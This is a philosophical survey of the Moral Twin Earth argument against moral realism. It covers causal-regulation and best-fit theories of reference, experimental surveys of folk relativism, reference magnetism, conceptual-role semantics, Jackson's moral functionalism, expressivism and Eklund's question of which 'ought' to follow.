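On a "best-fit" theory, a word refers to the property that would make the largest share of people's statements using it true. *Shifty morals* (2025) imagines two communities, Kantopia and Utilitas, which apply the word "permissible" as Kantians and utilitarians would. A different property best fits each community's usage, so the theory implies that the word refers to different things in the two places. This result doesn't change if facts outside people's minds help settle what the word refers to, because different properties may also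 regulate the word's use in each community.

In 2009 Horgan and Timmons used the recipe against analytic naturalism, which is associated with Frank Jackson. Elliott and Isserow explain in *Moral Kombat* (2024) that on this view "obligatory" refers to whichever property best fits the part that obligation plays in ordinary moral thinking, which includes the belief that people have weighty reasons to do what is obligatory. The twins' moral thinking differs somewhat from ours, so a different property may fit it best. Horgan and Timmons add that the theory is chauvinistic, because it builds human morality into moral concepts. It implies that creatures with a different morality would lack our concept of obligation, however much they cared about what they called their obligations.

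Sean Holland has extended the argument to theories that tie moral value to human responses. *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* objects that this extension succeeds only because he targets a direct response-dependent account. The rigidified view seems easy to attack with the Moral Twin Earth argument, since communities with different attitudes would use "wrong" for different properties.

Sayre-McCord's theory of moral kind terms is less vulnerable to this argument. If the best moral theory counted the things that regulate the use of "good" on both planets as the same kind, the word would have the same reference on both, even though the twins apply it to different acts. Expressivists can explain the disagreement as Hare did. Horgan and Timmons favour an account in that tradition, in which the meaning of "right" comes from its role in guiding choices.

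### Trusting our reaction to the story

In *Unreliable Intuitions* (2013), Jorn Sonderholm tries to explain away our reaction. According to Horgan and Timmons's *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth* (2015), a follower of Boyd could accept his explanation. If we would react the same way even if Boyd were right, our reaction is not evidence against him.

Putnam's example suggests how such an explanation might go. Astronauts who arrived on his planet in 1750, before anyone had analysed the liquid there, would have thought that the locals were talking about water. They would have been mistaken, even though they were competent speakers of English. Perhaps we think that the visitor and the twin are talking about the same thing because we, too, don't yet know the nature of what our moral terms refer to.

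Horgan and Timmons reply that we should trust the reaction because doing so gives the best overall explanation of why we have it. The comparison with 1750 also leaves out the fact that Horgan and Timmons tell us which property regulates each word, so we seem to have the information the astronauts lacked. But information of this kind is hard to take in when it concerns our own language. A reader who rejects consequentialism has to suppose that her own word "good" has always referred to producing the most happiness. She may accept this for the sake of the story but still judge the story by her own moral opinions.

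In *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, Dowell (2014) questions whether our reaction would be good evidence even if we understood the story perfectly. Linguists rely on native speakers' judgements because people who have learnt a language know, at least implicitly, how to use its words. We can say with some authority whether our word "water" applies to XYZ. But none of us has learnt Twin English, so Dowell doubts that our judgements about what its words mean are equally good evidence.

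We can know how to use the word "disagree" and still be unable to tell whether two strangers shouting in a language we don't speak disagree. So knowing how to use that word doesn't by itself answer Dowell's objection. But we know much more about the twins than about the strangers. Horgan and Timmons describe in some detail what the twins do with "good", and anthropologists translate unfamiliar words by observing what people do with them. Dowell's objection is strongest if we can't tell what a word refers to without having learnt to use it as its speakers do. If she is right, the argument loses its main evidence against every theory it targets, including Boyd's.

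Sinhababu, in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, removes the twin and the foreign language. In both of his cases, a single person keeps her moral beliefs although she recognises that they do not, or might not, match the facts that supposedly settle what her words mean. Suppose Rosa learned that the property regulating her use of "wrong" was weakening the authority of the old. She would probably think that something had distorted her judgements, rather than conclude that it is wrong to argue with her grandfather. Boyd can reply that this property would not meet his condition, since little of what Rosa says about wrongness is true of weakening the authority of the old. But this reply works less well when the property is closer to what she already believes, as producing the most happiness might be.

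Other critics think the comparison with water is unfair. Stephen Laurence, Eric Margolis and Angus Dawson pointed out in 1999 that there is no XYZ on Earth and no H₂O on Putnam's planet, whereas both moral planets contain acts that produce happiness and acts that conform to acceptable rules. If H₂O had also filled lakes and quenched thirst on Putnam's planet, nobody would have said that the local word "water" referred only to XYZ. Geirsson notes that Michael Rubin examined these differences and concluded that they do little to undermine our judgement about Moral Twin Earth.

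Levy (2011), in *Moore on Twin Earth*, complains that Horgan and Timmons leave out the facts we need to interpret the twins. Once we know why the twins differ from us, he argues, we will find either that they agree with us after all or that they are not making moral judgements. Suppose that any twin who kills an innocent person, even for good reasons, never recovers from the guilt, and that everyone who hears about the killing suffers too. A consequentialist from Earth might then agree that the twins should follow strict rules. Or suppose that the twins care about the rules for their own sake, like the rules of a ritual, whatever happens to anybody. We might then doubt that they were using a moral word.

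Levy's alternatives do not obviously cover every case. Horgan and Timmons stipulate that the twins use their words to reason about well-being, which makes it hard to dismiss them as ritualists. Many people on Earth also believe that killing an innocent person is wrong even when it would prevent more deaths, and we don't usually say that they secretly agree with consequentialists or that they have no moral opinions. If some people on Earth can hold moral views like these, it is hard to see why the inhabitants of a whole planet could not.

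A more drastic response is to accept that the visitor and the twin do not disagree, even if they seem to. Rubin (2014), in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth*, discusses several critics who recommend this to realists. This is easier to accept about an imaginary planet than about people we might meet. If the causal regulation of moral terms could diverge between planets, it could presumably diverge between continents that had little contact for long enough. A realist would then have to say that their inhabitants were not contradicting each other when they argued about human sacrifice.

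### Disagreeing about different properties

All these critics doubt our reaction or tell us to disregard it. A realist can also accept that the visitor and the twin disagree but deny that they must therefore be talking about the same property. As Finlay (2017) notes, some philosophers now argue that much ordinary moral disagreement involves no incompatible claims, so it is the critics of relativism who have something to explain.

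We have already seen two accounts of this kind, in which people with compatible beliefs have conflicting attitudes or dispute how to use a word. David Copp's *Milk, Honey, and the Good Life on Moral Twin Earth* (2000) argues that a good translation does not have to preserve reference exactly. We might sensibly translate a foreign word as "milk" even if it referred to the milk of a slightly different animal. In the same way, the visitors might be right to translate the twins' word as "good" although it names a different property. Horgan and Timmons (2000), in *Copping out on moral twin earth*, reply that Copp's efforts only show how deep the difficulty is. A loose translation may be good enough for buying milk, but it doesn't explain how two people contradict each other. If I say that the milk has run out and a foreigner says, of the other animal's milk, that it has not, we may both be right.

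Geirsson tries to fill this gap with Putnam's theory of meaning. On that theory, the meaning of "water" includes its reference, the grammatical fact that it is a mass noun, its classification as a liquid and a stereotype of something colourless and tasteless that quenches thirst. Oscar and his duplicate share all of this except the reference. Geirsson thinks that the visitor and the twin likewise share part of the meaning of "good", and that this makes a substantive disagreement possible. But Oscar and his duplicate don't disagree when one says that water is H₂O and the other says that it isn't, even though they share part of the meaning of "water". So the part of the meaning of "good" that the visitor and the twin share must do something that a stereotype of water does not, and the obvious candidate is guiding what people do.

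Elliott and Isserow offer the most detailed version of this reply. They distinguish a disagreement, in which two people have incompatible beliefs, from a dispute, in which people use words to try to express a disagreement. In their examples, Sonya comes from Earth and Kano comes from another world. The first dispute is merely verbal: Kano appears to say that it is fine to torture puppies for fun, and Sonya is horrified until she discovers that "torture" in his language means "play with". In another, he appears to say that it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun, and she discovers that his word "conscious" means "able to speak". They have misunderstood each other but still disagree, since Kano approves of torturing anything that can talk.

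People can also express disagreement with compatible claims. For example, Kano knows that a match will begin when it next rains. He sees storm clouds in the east and says that the match will begin soon. Sonya replies that the wind is blowing from the west. Both remarks could be true, but she has made clear that she thinks he is wrong.

Suppose Sonya says "giving to charity is obligatory" and Kano says "giving to charity is not obligatory". Elliott and Isserow grant, for the sake of argument, that the two speakers use "obligatory" to refer to different properties and that both sentences are true. But Sonya also believes that people usually have especially weighty reasons, apart from self-interest, to do what is obligatory, so she concludes that people have such reasons to give to charity. Kano believes the same about what he calls obligatory, and since that doesn't include giving to charity,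 he concludes that people usually have no such reasons to give. These conclusions are incompatible, and neither contains the word "obligatory". Kano must therefore reject either Sonya's claim that giving to charity is obligatory in her sense or her belief that people usually have such weighty reasons to do what is obligatory in that sense.

This works only if Sonya and Kano mean the same thing by "reason". Horgan and Timmons could repeat their argument for that word, imagining that different properties fit the two communities' use of it. Elliott and Isserow answer that people could understand reasons without having any moral concepts. Purely self-interested people would still weigh reasons for and against their actions, and could ask what they ought to do all things considered. But Sonya and Kano are arguing about reasons that do not come from self-interest, which self-interested people would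 have least use for. We would still need to know what makes it the case that the two communities are talking about the same thing when they discuss such reasons.

Clarke-Doane describes the conflict through a visitor who knows everything that both communities know. She knows which acts are good in our sense and which are good in the twins' sense, and this knowledge is consistent, but she still has to decide which sense to go by. If the twins' knowledge leads them to do what we think nobody should do, that seems as bad in practice as error. This suggests why we hear the visitor and the twin as disagreeing even if both are speaking the truth, because they recommend different things in the same situation.

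Realists and defenders of a best-fit theory can keep causal regulation if they adopt any of these replies. But the replies also help speaker relativists explain how Rosa and Karl can disagree. One attraction of Boyd's theory was that it explained this more simply, as a conflict of opinion about one property. If disagreement doesn't require a common property, moral disagreement gives us less reason to prefer realism to relativism.

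### Whether the two words would come to differ

In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* (2018), Väyrynen argues that Boyd does not need any of these replies. Horgan and Timmons assume that if the two communities apply "good" in different patterns, different properties regulate the word. Boyd's condition also requires that people tend to learn more about the property as they go on reasoning. People can meet this condition and still make serious errors. Boyd says, for example, that Newton's followers were talking about mass and energy even though they were very wrong about space and time.

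Suppose both communities went on reasoning about what is good, without self-interest or bad luck leading them astray, and their opinions converged. One community might adopt the other's view, or both might arrive at a new one. Väyrynen argues that the same property was then very probably regulating both words all along. Boyd's theory would imply that the communities had disagreed about that property, as most of us think. Boyd interprets past disagreements about slavery and the divine right of kings in the same way.

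Suppose instead that their opinions never converged. If realism is true, at most one of the communities is getting closer to the truth about goodness. Väyrynen sees three ways in which the other could have gone wrong, and argues that each of them weakens our judgement that the two words refer to the same thing:

- "Good" might not play the same role in that community's life. But our judgement depended largely on the assumption that it does.
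- The community might have started with too few true beliefs about goodness to learn more. But people on both planets encounter acts of both kinds, so we would expect their early beliefs to overlap, and if they did not, we might well wonder whether they were talking about goodness.
- Its methods of reasoning might not be reliable about goodness. But then its members might be using the same methods as we do to find out about something else, which Väyrynen calls "quoodness".

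He also considers a case in which the communities improve equally, but only in judging acts that both produce the most happiness and conform to an acceptable rule. Each might learn to apply "good" to more of these acts. Väyrynen replies that they would still disagree about why the acts are good. The twins would say that such an act would not be good if it broke the rule, even if it produced just as much happiness. The visitors would say that it would not be good if it produced less happiness, even if it kept the rule. These are moral opinions too, so at least one community still has many false ones, and the two communities again do not converge.

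Whether this is an escape depends on what we say about communities that never converge. If both reasoned carefully for a million years and still held opposite views about killing the innocent, some of us would begin to suspect, with Väyrynen, that they were talking about different subjects. But this suspicion seems to come from assuming that people who shared a subject would have settled the question by then. Those who think a moral question can remain unsettled forever will not share it. It is also hard to say which community has lost touch with goodness, since each would name the other and a description of the two planets without moral words would give us no reason to favour either.

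Realists could avoid the problem if they could show that everyone would converge. One strategy, which commentators trace to Merli's *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), is to let the reference of moral words depend on improved versions of people's opinions rather than their actual ones. But it is hard to say what counts as an improvement. If it only means making opinions informed and coherent, people with different starting points may end up with different but coherent opinions. If it means starting from the right moral opinions, we need to know which those are before we can say what "right" refers to. Smith faced the same difficulty when he claimed that reason would lead everyone to the same desires.

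Väyrynen's reply is available only to theories that include Boyd's condition. He takes no view on whether it would help analytic naturalists, and a best-fit theory has no such condition, since it takes "right" to refer to the property that best fits what people say now. Naturalists who have neither Boyd's condition nor an argument for convergence must therefore question our reaction to the story or explain how people can disagree when their terms refer to different properties.

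### What people say when researchers ask them

Horgan and Timmons present our reaction to their story as one that competent speakers share. Psychologists and philosophers have tested related claims, usually by describing two people who make opposite moral judgements and asking participants whether one of the two must be wrong.

Early results suggested that most people think only one side of a moral disagreement can be right. In a 2004 study by Shaun Nichols, about 78 per cent of participants said that one person was right and the other wrong about whether it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it. In 2008, Goodwin and Darley found that 70 per cent of participants thought someone who disagreed with them in moral cases was surely mistaken. In a study of children by Wainryb and colleagues, all the five- and seven-year-olds and 94 per cent of the nine-year-olds said that only one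 side could be right about hitting and kicking.

Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), suspected that participants had assumed that both people came from the same culture. If one person says that January is a winter month and another denies it, a listener will probably think that one of them is wrong, unless she realises that they live in different hemispheres. The researchers therefore varied who was making the judgement. In one story, Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive. In another, Dylan stabs a passer-by to test a new knife. A classmate of the participant thinks the act is wrong, and somebody else thinks it is permissible. That other person is Sam, an ordinary student at the same college; a member of the Mamilons, an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon; or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in love or friendship,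 whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. The table gives the average ratings in two of the studies.

| Participants | Sam | A Mamilon | A Pentar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 223 students in New York, each given one kind of judge | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 61 students in Charleston, each given all three | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |

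The second row suggests that people stand by these differences when they can compare the cases side by side. Opinions varied widely, though, with standard deviations of about 2 points in every group. A study of 151 students in Singapore found the same pattern but a weaker effect. Another, of 118 students, found that responses depended on who was judging the act, and that changing the nationality of the person who committed it had no overall effect.

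Two further studies tested whether participants were relativists about everything, or had misunderstood the question. Eighty-eight students read about a classmate and a Mamilon who disagreed either about a moral matter, such as robbing the Red Cross to pay for a holiday, or about a plain fact, such as whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew in by helicopter. Agreement that one of them must be wrong averaged 3.3 for the moral matters and 5.5 for the factual ones. In the last study, of 90 students, the researchers asked some participants whether one of the beliefs must be incorrect, and others whether one of the people must lack a good reason for their belief. On the moral matters, agreement averaged 2.93 for the first question and 4.4 for the second. So participants do not seem to have meant only that a Mamilon could have a good reason for a false belief.

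These results count against the claim that ordinary people take all moral questions to have a single answer. They have less bearing on Moral Twin Earth, because Horgan and Timmons made the twins as similar to us as they could, while the researchers made the Pentars as different as they could. Participants may have thought that a creature who cares about pentagons is not talking about morality, much as Levy suggests we might conclude about some twins. The Mamilons are a closer match to the twins, and the average response about them in the first study was near the middle of the scale.

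The researchers also did not ask whether the two people disagree. Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe (2018) asked both whether speakers disagree and whether at least one of them must be mistaken. In one of their examples, Jim, an American, says that what Dylan did is morally wrong, and Yör, who comes from a very different culture, says that it isn't. In some cases, people tended to say that two such speakers disagree but that neither has to be mistaken. Khoo and Knobe think these cases are a problem for any theory on which moral disagreement always involves incompatible claims. If so, the evidence counts against the second premise of the Moral Twin Earth argument, since people seem willing to say that two speakers disagree even when both may be right. But it does not show whether people think the two speakers' words refer to different things. A relativist about truth like MacFarlane would say that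 the words mean the same and that each claim is true by its own speaker's standards.

Later work has cast doubt on how much the answers reveal. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) used a new survey designed to meet criticisms of earlier ones, and most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Beebe, in *How Different Kinds of Disagreement Impact Folk Metaethical Judgments*, reports that people treat statements condemning wrongdoing as more objective than statements praising good acts, so answers may depend on whether the story uses "wrong" or "good". Moss and colleagues (2025) found that people see relativists as more tolerant and empathic than objectivists, and objectivists as more morally serious. They suggest that participants may give relativist or objectivist answers partly to signal how tolerant they are. A student who says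 that a Mamilon need not be wrong may be trying not to sound arrogant. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, a review, explains that critics also argue that only considered judgements from competent speakers are evidence about what moral words mean, and that surveys are badly suited to collecting them.

John Park, one of the researchers on the 2011 study, tested Horgan and Timmons's story directly. In his blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2018), he reports that he simplified the story to the reading level of a fifteen-year-old and asked people whether the Earthling and the twin were talking about the same thing or different things when they used moral words.

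| Participants | Same thing | Different things | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 people in the United States | 28% | 70% | 2% |
| 102 people in Singapore | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| 53 people with doctorates in philosophy | 40% | 41% | 19% |

Most of the lay participants gave the answer that Boyd's theory predicts if different properties regulate the two words, while the philosophers split almost evenly. Park was still trying to replicate these results when he reported them. He concluded that different theories of reference may be true of different people, even within one culture. Answers to a single question are slim support for such a broad conclusion. Boyd's theory also makes the reference of "good" depend on how a whole community uses the word over time, not on each member's judgment about Moral Twin Earth.

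Park's results show that Horgan and Timmons cannot assume that everybody shares their view of what the words refer to. But Park asked what the speakers were talking about, whereas the argument's third premise is that they disagree. A reader of his post objected that people might judge that the two really disagree without seeing what follows, since people are often comfortable with inconsistent beliefs. Khoo and Knobe's findings, however, suggest that there may be no inconsistency. Some of Park's participants may have thought that the Earthling and the twin disagreed even though they were talking about different things. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the same people both questions about the same pair of planets.

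## What could keep moral words on one subject

Many philosophers, unlike most of the lay people Park surveyed, think the visitor from Earth and the twin are talking about the same thing when they argue about what is good. If these philosophers are right, something keeps moral words referring to the same thing even when people's values differ greatly. Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, describes this as a kind of referential stability and tries to explain it.

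"Water" lacks this stability because its reference depends on which liquid the speakers have around them. "Red" lacks it because its reference depends on how speakers apply the word. If another community applied its word "red" to some of the shades we call orange, we would say that it drew the line in a different place, and nobody would think that either community was mistaken. But the reference of "ought" does not seem to change with speakers' surroundings or with their habits of applying the word, and we need to explain why.

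Stability is different from rigidity. Let f(c, w) be the property that a word picks out when community c uses it to describe world w. The word is rigid, as c uses it, if f(c, w) stays the same when w changes, and it is stable if f(c, w) stays the same when c changes. "Water" is rigid on both of Putnam's planets but not stable. "The most common liquid in the universe" is stable but not rigid, because both communities would use it to pick out the same liquid in any one world, but different liquids in different worlds.

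The change-of-values test holds c fixed, so stability matters only for the separate question of whether the drugged people are mistaken about cruelty or are now talking about something else.

Another community could use the sound of any word to mean something else. If some people used "wrong" for anything purple, their word would not refer to wrongness. The claim that moral words are stable therefore covers only communities that use them much as we do when deciding what to do and whom to blame. Anyone who explains stability has to show how that much similarity could be enough for the words to refer to the same thing.

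### Properties that attract reference

People have often mistaken pyrite, or fool's gold, for gold. If "gold" referred to whatever best fitted the way they used the word, it would refer to a mixed category of gold and the pieces of pyrite they called "gold", and calling those pieces "gold" would not have been a mistake. David Lewis suggested in the 1980s that what a word refers to depends on both fit with usage and eligibility. Some properties are more eligible than others because they mark real divisions in nature. Being gold is much more eligible than belonging to the mixed category, so "gold" refers to gold even though the mixed category fits people's usage slightly better.

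The view philosophers call reference magnetism implies that people can use a word in somewhat different ways and still refer to the same property. One community might mistake pyrite for gold and another might mistake brass for gold, but both would be talking about gold. In 2016 Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson used the view to explain why moral words are especially stable in what they refer to.

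We can illustrate how this could work with invented scores for Horgan and Timmons's two planets. For each community, we score two properties on how well they fit its use of "good", add a score for each property's eligibility, and take the word to refer to the property with the higher total.

| Property | Fit on Earth | Fit on Moral Twin Earth | Eligibility | Total on Earth | Total on Moral Twin Earth |
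|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the most happiness | 9 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Conforming to an acceptable rule | 6 | 9 | 5 | 11 | 14 |

If reference depended only on fit with usage, "good" would refer to different properties on the two planets. Once we include eligibility, it refers to conforming to an acceptable rule on both, because that property's 4-point advantage in eligibility outweighs its 3-point disadvantage in fitting Earth's usage. People on Earth are then wrong whenever they call it good to break such a rule for the sake of happiness. If conforming to a rule fitted Earth's usage 5 points worse than producing happiness does, "good" would again refer to different properties on the two planets. So eligibility can keep a word on one subject only if usage does not diverge too far.

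Whether any moral property is eligible enough depends on what makes a property eligible. Lewis thought a property was more eligible the more simply we could define it in terms of the fundamental properties that physicists look for. Being an electron does well by this measure. Boyd's cluster of human goods does very badly, and producing the most happiness can hardly do much better. Realists who follow Moore can say that goodness is itself a fundamental property, which would make it extremely eligible. But they have to defend a kind of property that many of Moore's readers found too mysterious to believe in.

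Mark van Roojen has suggested that eligibility may depend on the discipline. Being a predator is complicated to define in physical terms but important in ecology, and a property that is important in ethics might be eligible for ethical words in the same way. But the twins could say the same about whatever property is important in their own inquiry, so we would need a reason to think that their inquiry is the same as ours.

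Someone who doubts that moral properties are this eligible can still use the theory to explain why moral words *seem* stable. Perhaps we think the twins are talking about our subject because we assume that morality marks a real division, whether or not it does.

### A word's part in forming intentions

Logical words seem stable whether or not they refer to anything especially eligible. If people infer "it is cold and it is dark" from the two separate statements, and each statement from the combined one, the word they use to join them means "and", wherever they live. Ralph Wedgwood argued in *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001) that moral words likewise get their meaning from their role in practical reasoning. He thought this role also determines which property or relation, if any, a moral word stands for.

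Sinclair (2017) explains in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts* that Wedgwood thinks a single basic rule governs the judgement that one act is, all things considered, a better thing for me to do than another. If I accept that going home is better than staying, I am committed to intending to go home rather than stay, if I do either. Wedgwood means that if it is rational for me to accept the judgement, it is rational for me to have the intention, at least if the question of whether to have it arises.

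To get from this rule to a reference, Wedgwood assumes that intentions and preferences can be correct or incorrect, as beliefs can. "Better" then has to refer to a relation that meets two conditions:

- Whenever the judgement that x is better than y is correct, the intention to do x rather than y is the only correct one.
- Whenever that intention is correct, so is the judgement.

He concludes that x is better than y if and only if it is correct to prefer doing x and a mistake to prefer doing y.

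The drugged people form intentions by the same rule. If one of them decides that tormenting a cat is a better way to spend the afternoon than reading, she intends to torment the cat. On Wedgwood's account, her word "better" therefore refers to the same relation as ours, even though her love of cruelty affects what she applies it to. What she says is false unless it is correct for her to prefer tormenting the cat.

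Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, object that Wedgwood "cannot get so much for so little". Someone who tossed a coin to decide what to call "better", and always formed the matching intention, would comply with Wedgwood's rule, but nothing she did would suggest that she was trying to track a relation in the world. By contrast, people who understand "green" tend to apply it to green things when they see them.

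Sinclair turns this objection into a dilemma. If the role alone settles what the word refers to, we have no reason to think the word refers to any property in the world. If something else helps to settle it, two words could have exactly the same role even though only one of them refers to such a property. Understanding either word would take the same abilities, yet the two would contribute differently to the truth of what people said. Sinclair finds this implausible.

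According to Sinclair, Wedgwood thinks we have independent arguments that moral words refer to properties, so the role only has to determine which ones. But it cannot do that on its own, because it picks out whichever preferences are correct, and people with different values disagree about which those are. This disagreement need not be a problem for a theory of reference, since people used "water" for centuries without knowing which substance it named. But it would be a serious problem if there were two equally good standards of correctness, because the role would not determine which one applies.

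Williams relies on moral assumptions more openly. On his approach, we interpret people's words in the way that makes them most reasonable, where being reasonable includes responding to good reasons as well as being consistent. Suppose people on both planets avoid the acts they call "wrong" and resent anyone who commits them. This is most reasonable if the word refers to acts that really deserve avoidance and resentment. If only one property makes acts deserve this, "wrong" refers to that property on both planets. Williams distinguishes his account from earlier versions of reference magnetism, and it does not require wrongness to be a fundamental property. But it depends on claims about what people have reason to do, so it won't reassure anyone who wonders whether there are such reasons.

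Accounts based on intentions also fit some words better than others. If Rosa thinks it would be better, all things considered, to stay, but she intends to leave, she seems irrational. If Karl thinks it is wrong to lie on his tax return but intends to do it anyway, he may be dishonest but not irrational. "Wrong" therefore needs a different role, perhaps one that involves blame.

In another paper, Väyrynen questions the usual assumption that a moral word's practical role is part of its meaning. Someone who says "I ought to eat more iron" reveals that she is motivated to do so. Someone who says "this soup is cold" may likewise reveal that she wants it heated, but this desire is not part of what "cold" means. If moral words work the same way, two communities' words could have the same practical role and still differ in meaning.

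### Jackson's moral functionalism

Frank Jackson's version of analytic naturalism, which he calls moral functionalism, gives moral words a much richer role. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), he starts from folk morality, the network of moral opinions that people draw on when they argue about what is right. Some are about which acts, described in ordinary terms, are right or wrong, such as the opinion that killing for money is wrong. Others connect moral words to each other, such as the opinion that it is usually wrong to violate people's rights. Still others connect moral judgements to motivation.

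To work out what moral words refer to, Jackson uses a method that Lewis had developed for the terms of scientific theories. We write the whole of folk morality as one long sentence, M(right, wrong, good, ...), and replace each moral word with a variable:

M(x₁, x₂, x₃, ...)

"Wrong" refers to the property that replaces x₂ in the only list of properties that makes this sentence true. Similarly, a detective can identify three thieves by saying that one stole the keys, another copied them and a third opened the safe, if only one trio fits that description. The long sentence contains no moral words, so philosophers could use this method to show that wrongness is a natural property even though nobody can define "wrong" in a few words.

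Our present opinions probably contain mistakes and contradictions, and if they do, no list of properties would make the sentence true. Jackson therefore uses mature folk morality, the set of opinions that our present ones would develop into after thorough discussion and reflection. If we describe the drugged world using our own mature morality, cruelty is still wrong there even though the people there approve of it, so long as our own reflection would not lead us to approve of it too.

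But the moralities of two communities might mature differently. If people on Earth and the twins still disagreed about killing the innocent after centuries of discussion, the two long sentences would differ, different properties might make them true, and neither community would be wrong about what it called good. Jackson thinks folk morality itself includes the expectation that moral opinions will converge, but he accepts that groups whose opinions never converged would mean different things by their moral words. As we saw, people's moral opinions may still differ even when they are informed and coherent.

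A functionalist could try to restore stability by including only opinions that both communities share, such as that suffering matters and that people have reason to avoid what is wrong. Both communities would then assign the same roles to their moral words, but several properties might meet so few requirements equally well. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* (Freiman 2014) describes a general dilemma of this kind that Horgan and Timmons pose for naturalists. If a theory of reference allows "good" to refer to properties from rival moral theories, it leaves the word's reference indeterminate. If it is precise enough to exclude the rivals, critics can use the Moral Twin Earth recipe against it, and the theory leads to relativism.

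Freiman's solution is based on Peter Geach's suggestion that "good" works like "big". A big ant and a big elephant are different sizes, because each is big for the kind of thing it is. Similarly, what makes a good lens depends on what lenses are, and what makes a morally good human being depends on what human beings are. On this view, no single property makes all good things good, just as no single property makes both a Vermeer and a gold coin genuine.

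If facts about human nature settle the standards for human beings, then when two human communities disagree about those standards, at least one of them is mistaken. But Horgan and Timmons's twins feel more guilt and less sympathy than we do. If that makes them a different kind of creature, a good twin might be quite unlike a good human being, and the visitor and the twin could again both be right.

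### A shared function without a shared property

Expressivists think both communities' words can mean the same thing without referring to a shared property. Allan Gibbard holds that to think one ought to leave a burning house is, roughly, to plan to leave if one is ever in that position. People everywhere have to decide what to do, and a word they use to state and discuss their plans could mean "ought" whatever those plans are. Horgan and Timmons give a similar explanation of why the words on their two planets share a meaning, though they also count moral judgements as a special kind of belief that does not describe anything.

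Sinclair prefers expressivism to Wedgwood's view because expressivists can keep the link between moral judgement and motivation without claiming that this link picks out a property in the world. Like Stevenson, Sinclair treats moral disagreement as a conflict of attitude, which would explain how the visitor and the twin can disagree.

An expressivist can still say that "wrong" refers to wrongness. In the undemanding sense of reference that Sinclair describes, this need only mean that "stealing is wrong" is true if and only if stealing is wrong, and likewise for other acts. If we translate the twins' word as "wrong" because of its function, we can say that it also refers to wrongness and that the twins often misapply it. But this shared reference would not explain why the two words mean the same, because we have to decide how to translate the twins' word before we can say that it refers to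 wrongness.

Expressivists face the difficulties with conditionals and "not wrong" discussed earlier, and they also need to say which attitudes are moral ones. If two communities' words mean the same thing because they express the same kind of attitude, expressivists must also say how similar the attitudes have to be. Guilt, disgust and a plan to avoid an act can all make a person condemn it, but they are different states of mind.

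### Blackburn on approving of cruelty

Using the example of kicking dogs, Simon Blackburn argues in *Spreading the Word* (1984) that "if we approved of cruelty, it would be right" is a moral claim, not a neutral consequence of the theory that moral language expresses our attitudes. The claim expresses an attitude, which we can share or reject.

The moral conditional "if dogs enjoyed being kicked, it would be all right to kick them" expresses a willingness to base one's attitude to kicking dogs on whether they enjoy it. Similarly, "if we approved of kicking dogs, it would be right" expresses a willingness to base that attitude on whether people approve of it. Most of us think approval is a terrible basis for deciding. We object to kicking dogs because it hurts them, and it would hurt them just as much if we approved of it. We therefore reject the second conditional and say that kicking dogs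 would still be wrong.

Rigidifying gave the same verdict, but it did so by defining wrongness partly in terms of our actual disapproval. Blackburn calls the act wrong because of the dog's pain. On the rigidified view, the drugged people also speak truly when they say "cruelty is not wrong". Blackburn can say that they are mistaken, because their word has the same function as ours and he rejects the opinion they express with it.

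The rigidified view also implied that cruelty is not wrong if it turns out that we actually approve of it. Blackburn can reject this as one more bad moral claim, since we would have learnt something dreadful about ourselves but nothing in favour of cruelty.

A critic may still think that this only restates the worry. We reject the conditional because of our present standards, but the worry was about what entitles us to rely on them. A drugged expressivist could use the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. She could say that cruelty would still be harmless fun if everybody came to condemn it, and that it would be foolish to let other people's squeamishness settle the question. Expressivism would not help us show that she was wrong.

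Blackburn can agree, because he thinks we need a moral argument to show that she is wrong, and the dog's pain gives us one. If the critic says that neither outlook is really better than the other, Blackburn will treat that as a moral opinion too, and a bad one. He can accept that our upbringing and biology caused our attitudes. But he sees no sense in which wrongness depends on those attitudes, apart from the moral claim he has already rejected.

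Blackburn has therefore shown that expressivism does not commit us to saying that approval makes cruelty right. He has not given a reason to trust our standards that doesn't rely on those standards, and he thinks it makes no sense to ask for one. That view is hard to refute, because realists also have to rely on their own moral judgement when they decide which acts are wrong.

But realists can at least say that if all our standards were mistaken, they would fail to match the property of wrongness. Expressivists find such error harder to explain. Blackburn suggests that when I admit I might be wrong, I am admitting that I might change my mind if I improved my outlook, for instance by becoming better informed or more sympathetic. Andy Egan argued in 2007 that this suggestion creates an odd asymmetry between me and everyone else. I can think that other people hold mistaken opinions that they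 would keep through every change they would consider an improvement, but I cannot think this of myself, since an opinion I would keep through every such improvement would not be a mistake in Blackburn's sense. An expressivist could deny that Blackburn's suggestion defines error, but would then need another account of what I fear when I fear that I am incurably wrong.

### Which "ought" to follow

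Suppose another community's word "ought" has exactly the same role as ours. People there use it to deliberate and give advice, and they normally do what they say they ought to do. But suppose it refers to a different property, so that when killing one person would save five, "you ought to kill the one" is true in our language and "you ought not to kill the one" is true in theirs. Matti Eklund, in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), asks what would make our word the one to follow.

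It is true that we ought to do what we ought to do, but this doesn't answer the question, because the other community can say the same thing using its own word. Let "ought\*" be our name for their "ought". We ought to follow "ought", and we ought\* to follow "ought\*". If we ask which of them we *really* ought to follow, we are using our own word again, so the answer is trivial and settles nothing. Some realists believe that the world itself favours certain ways of acting. Eklund's example is a problem for them because they seem to need a further question about which word to follow, and that question is hard to put into words.

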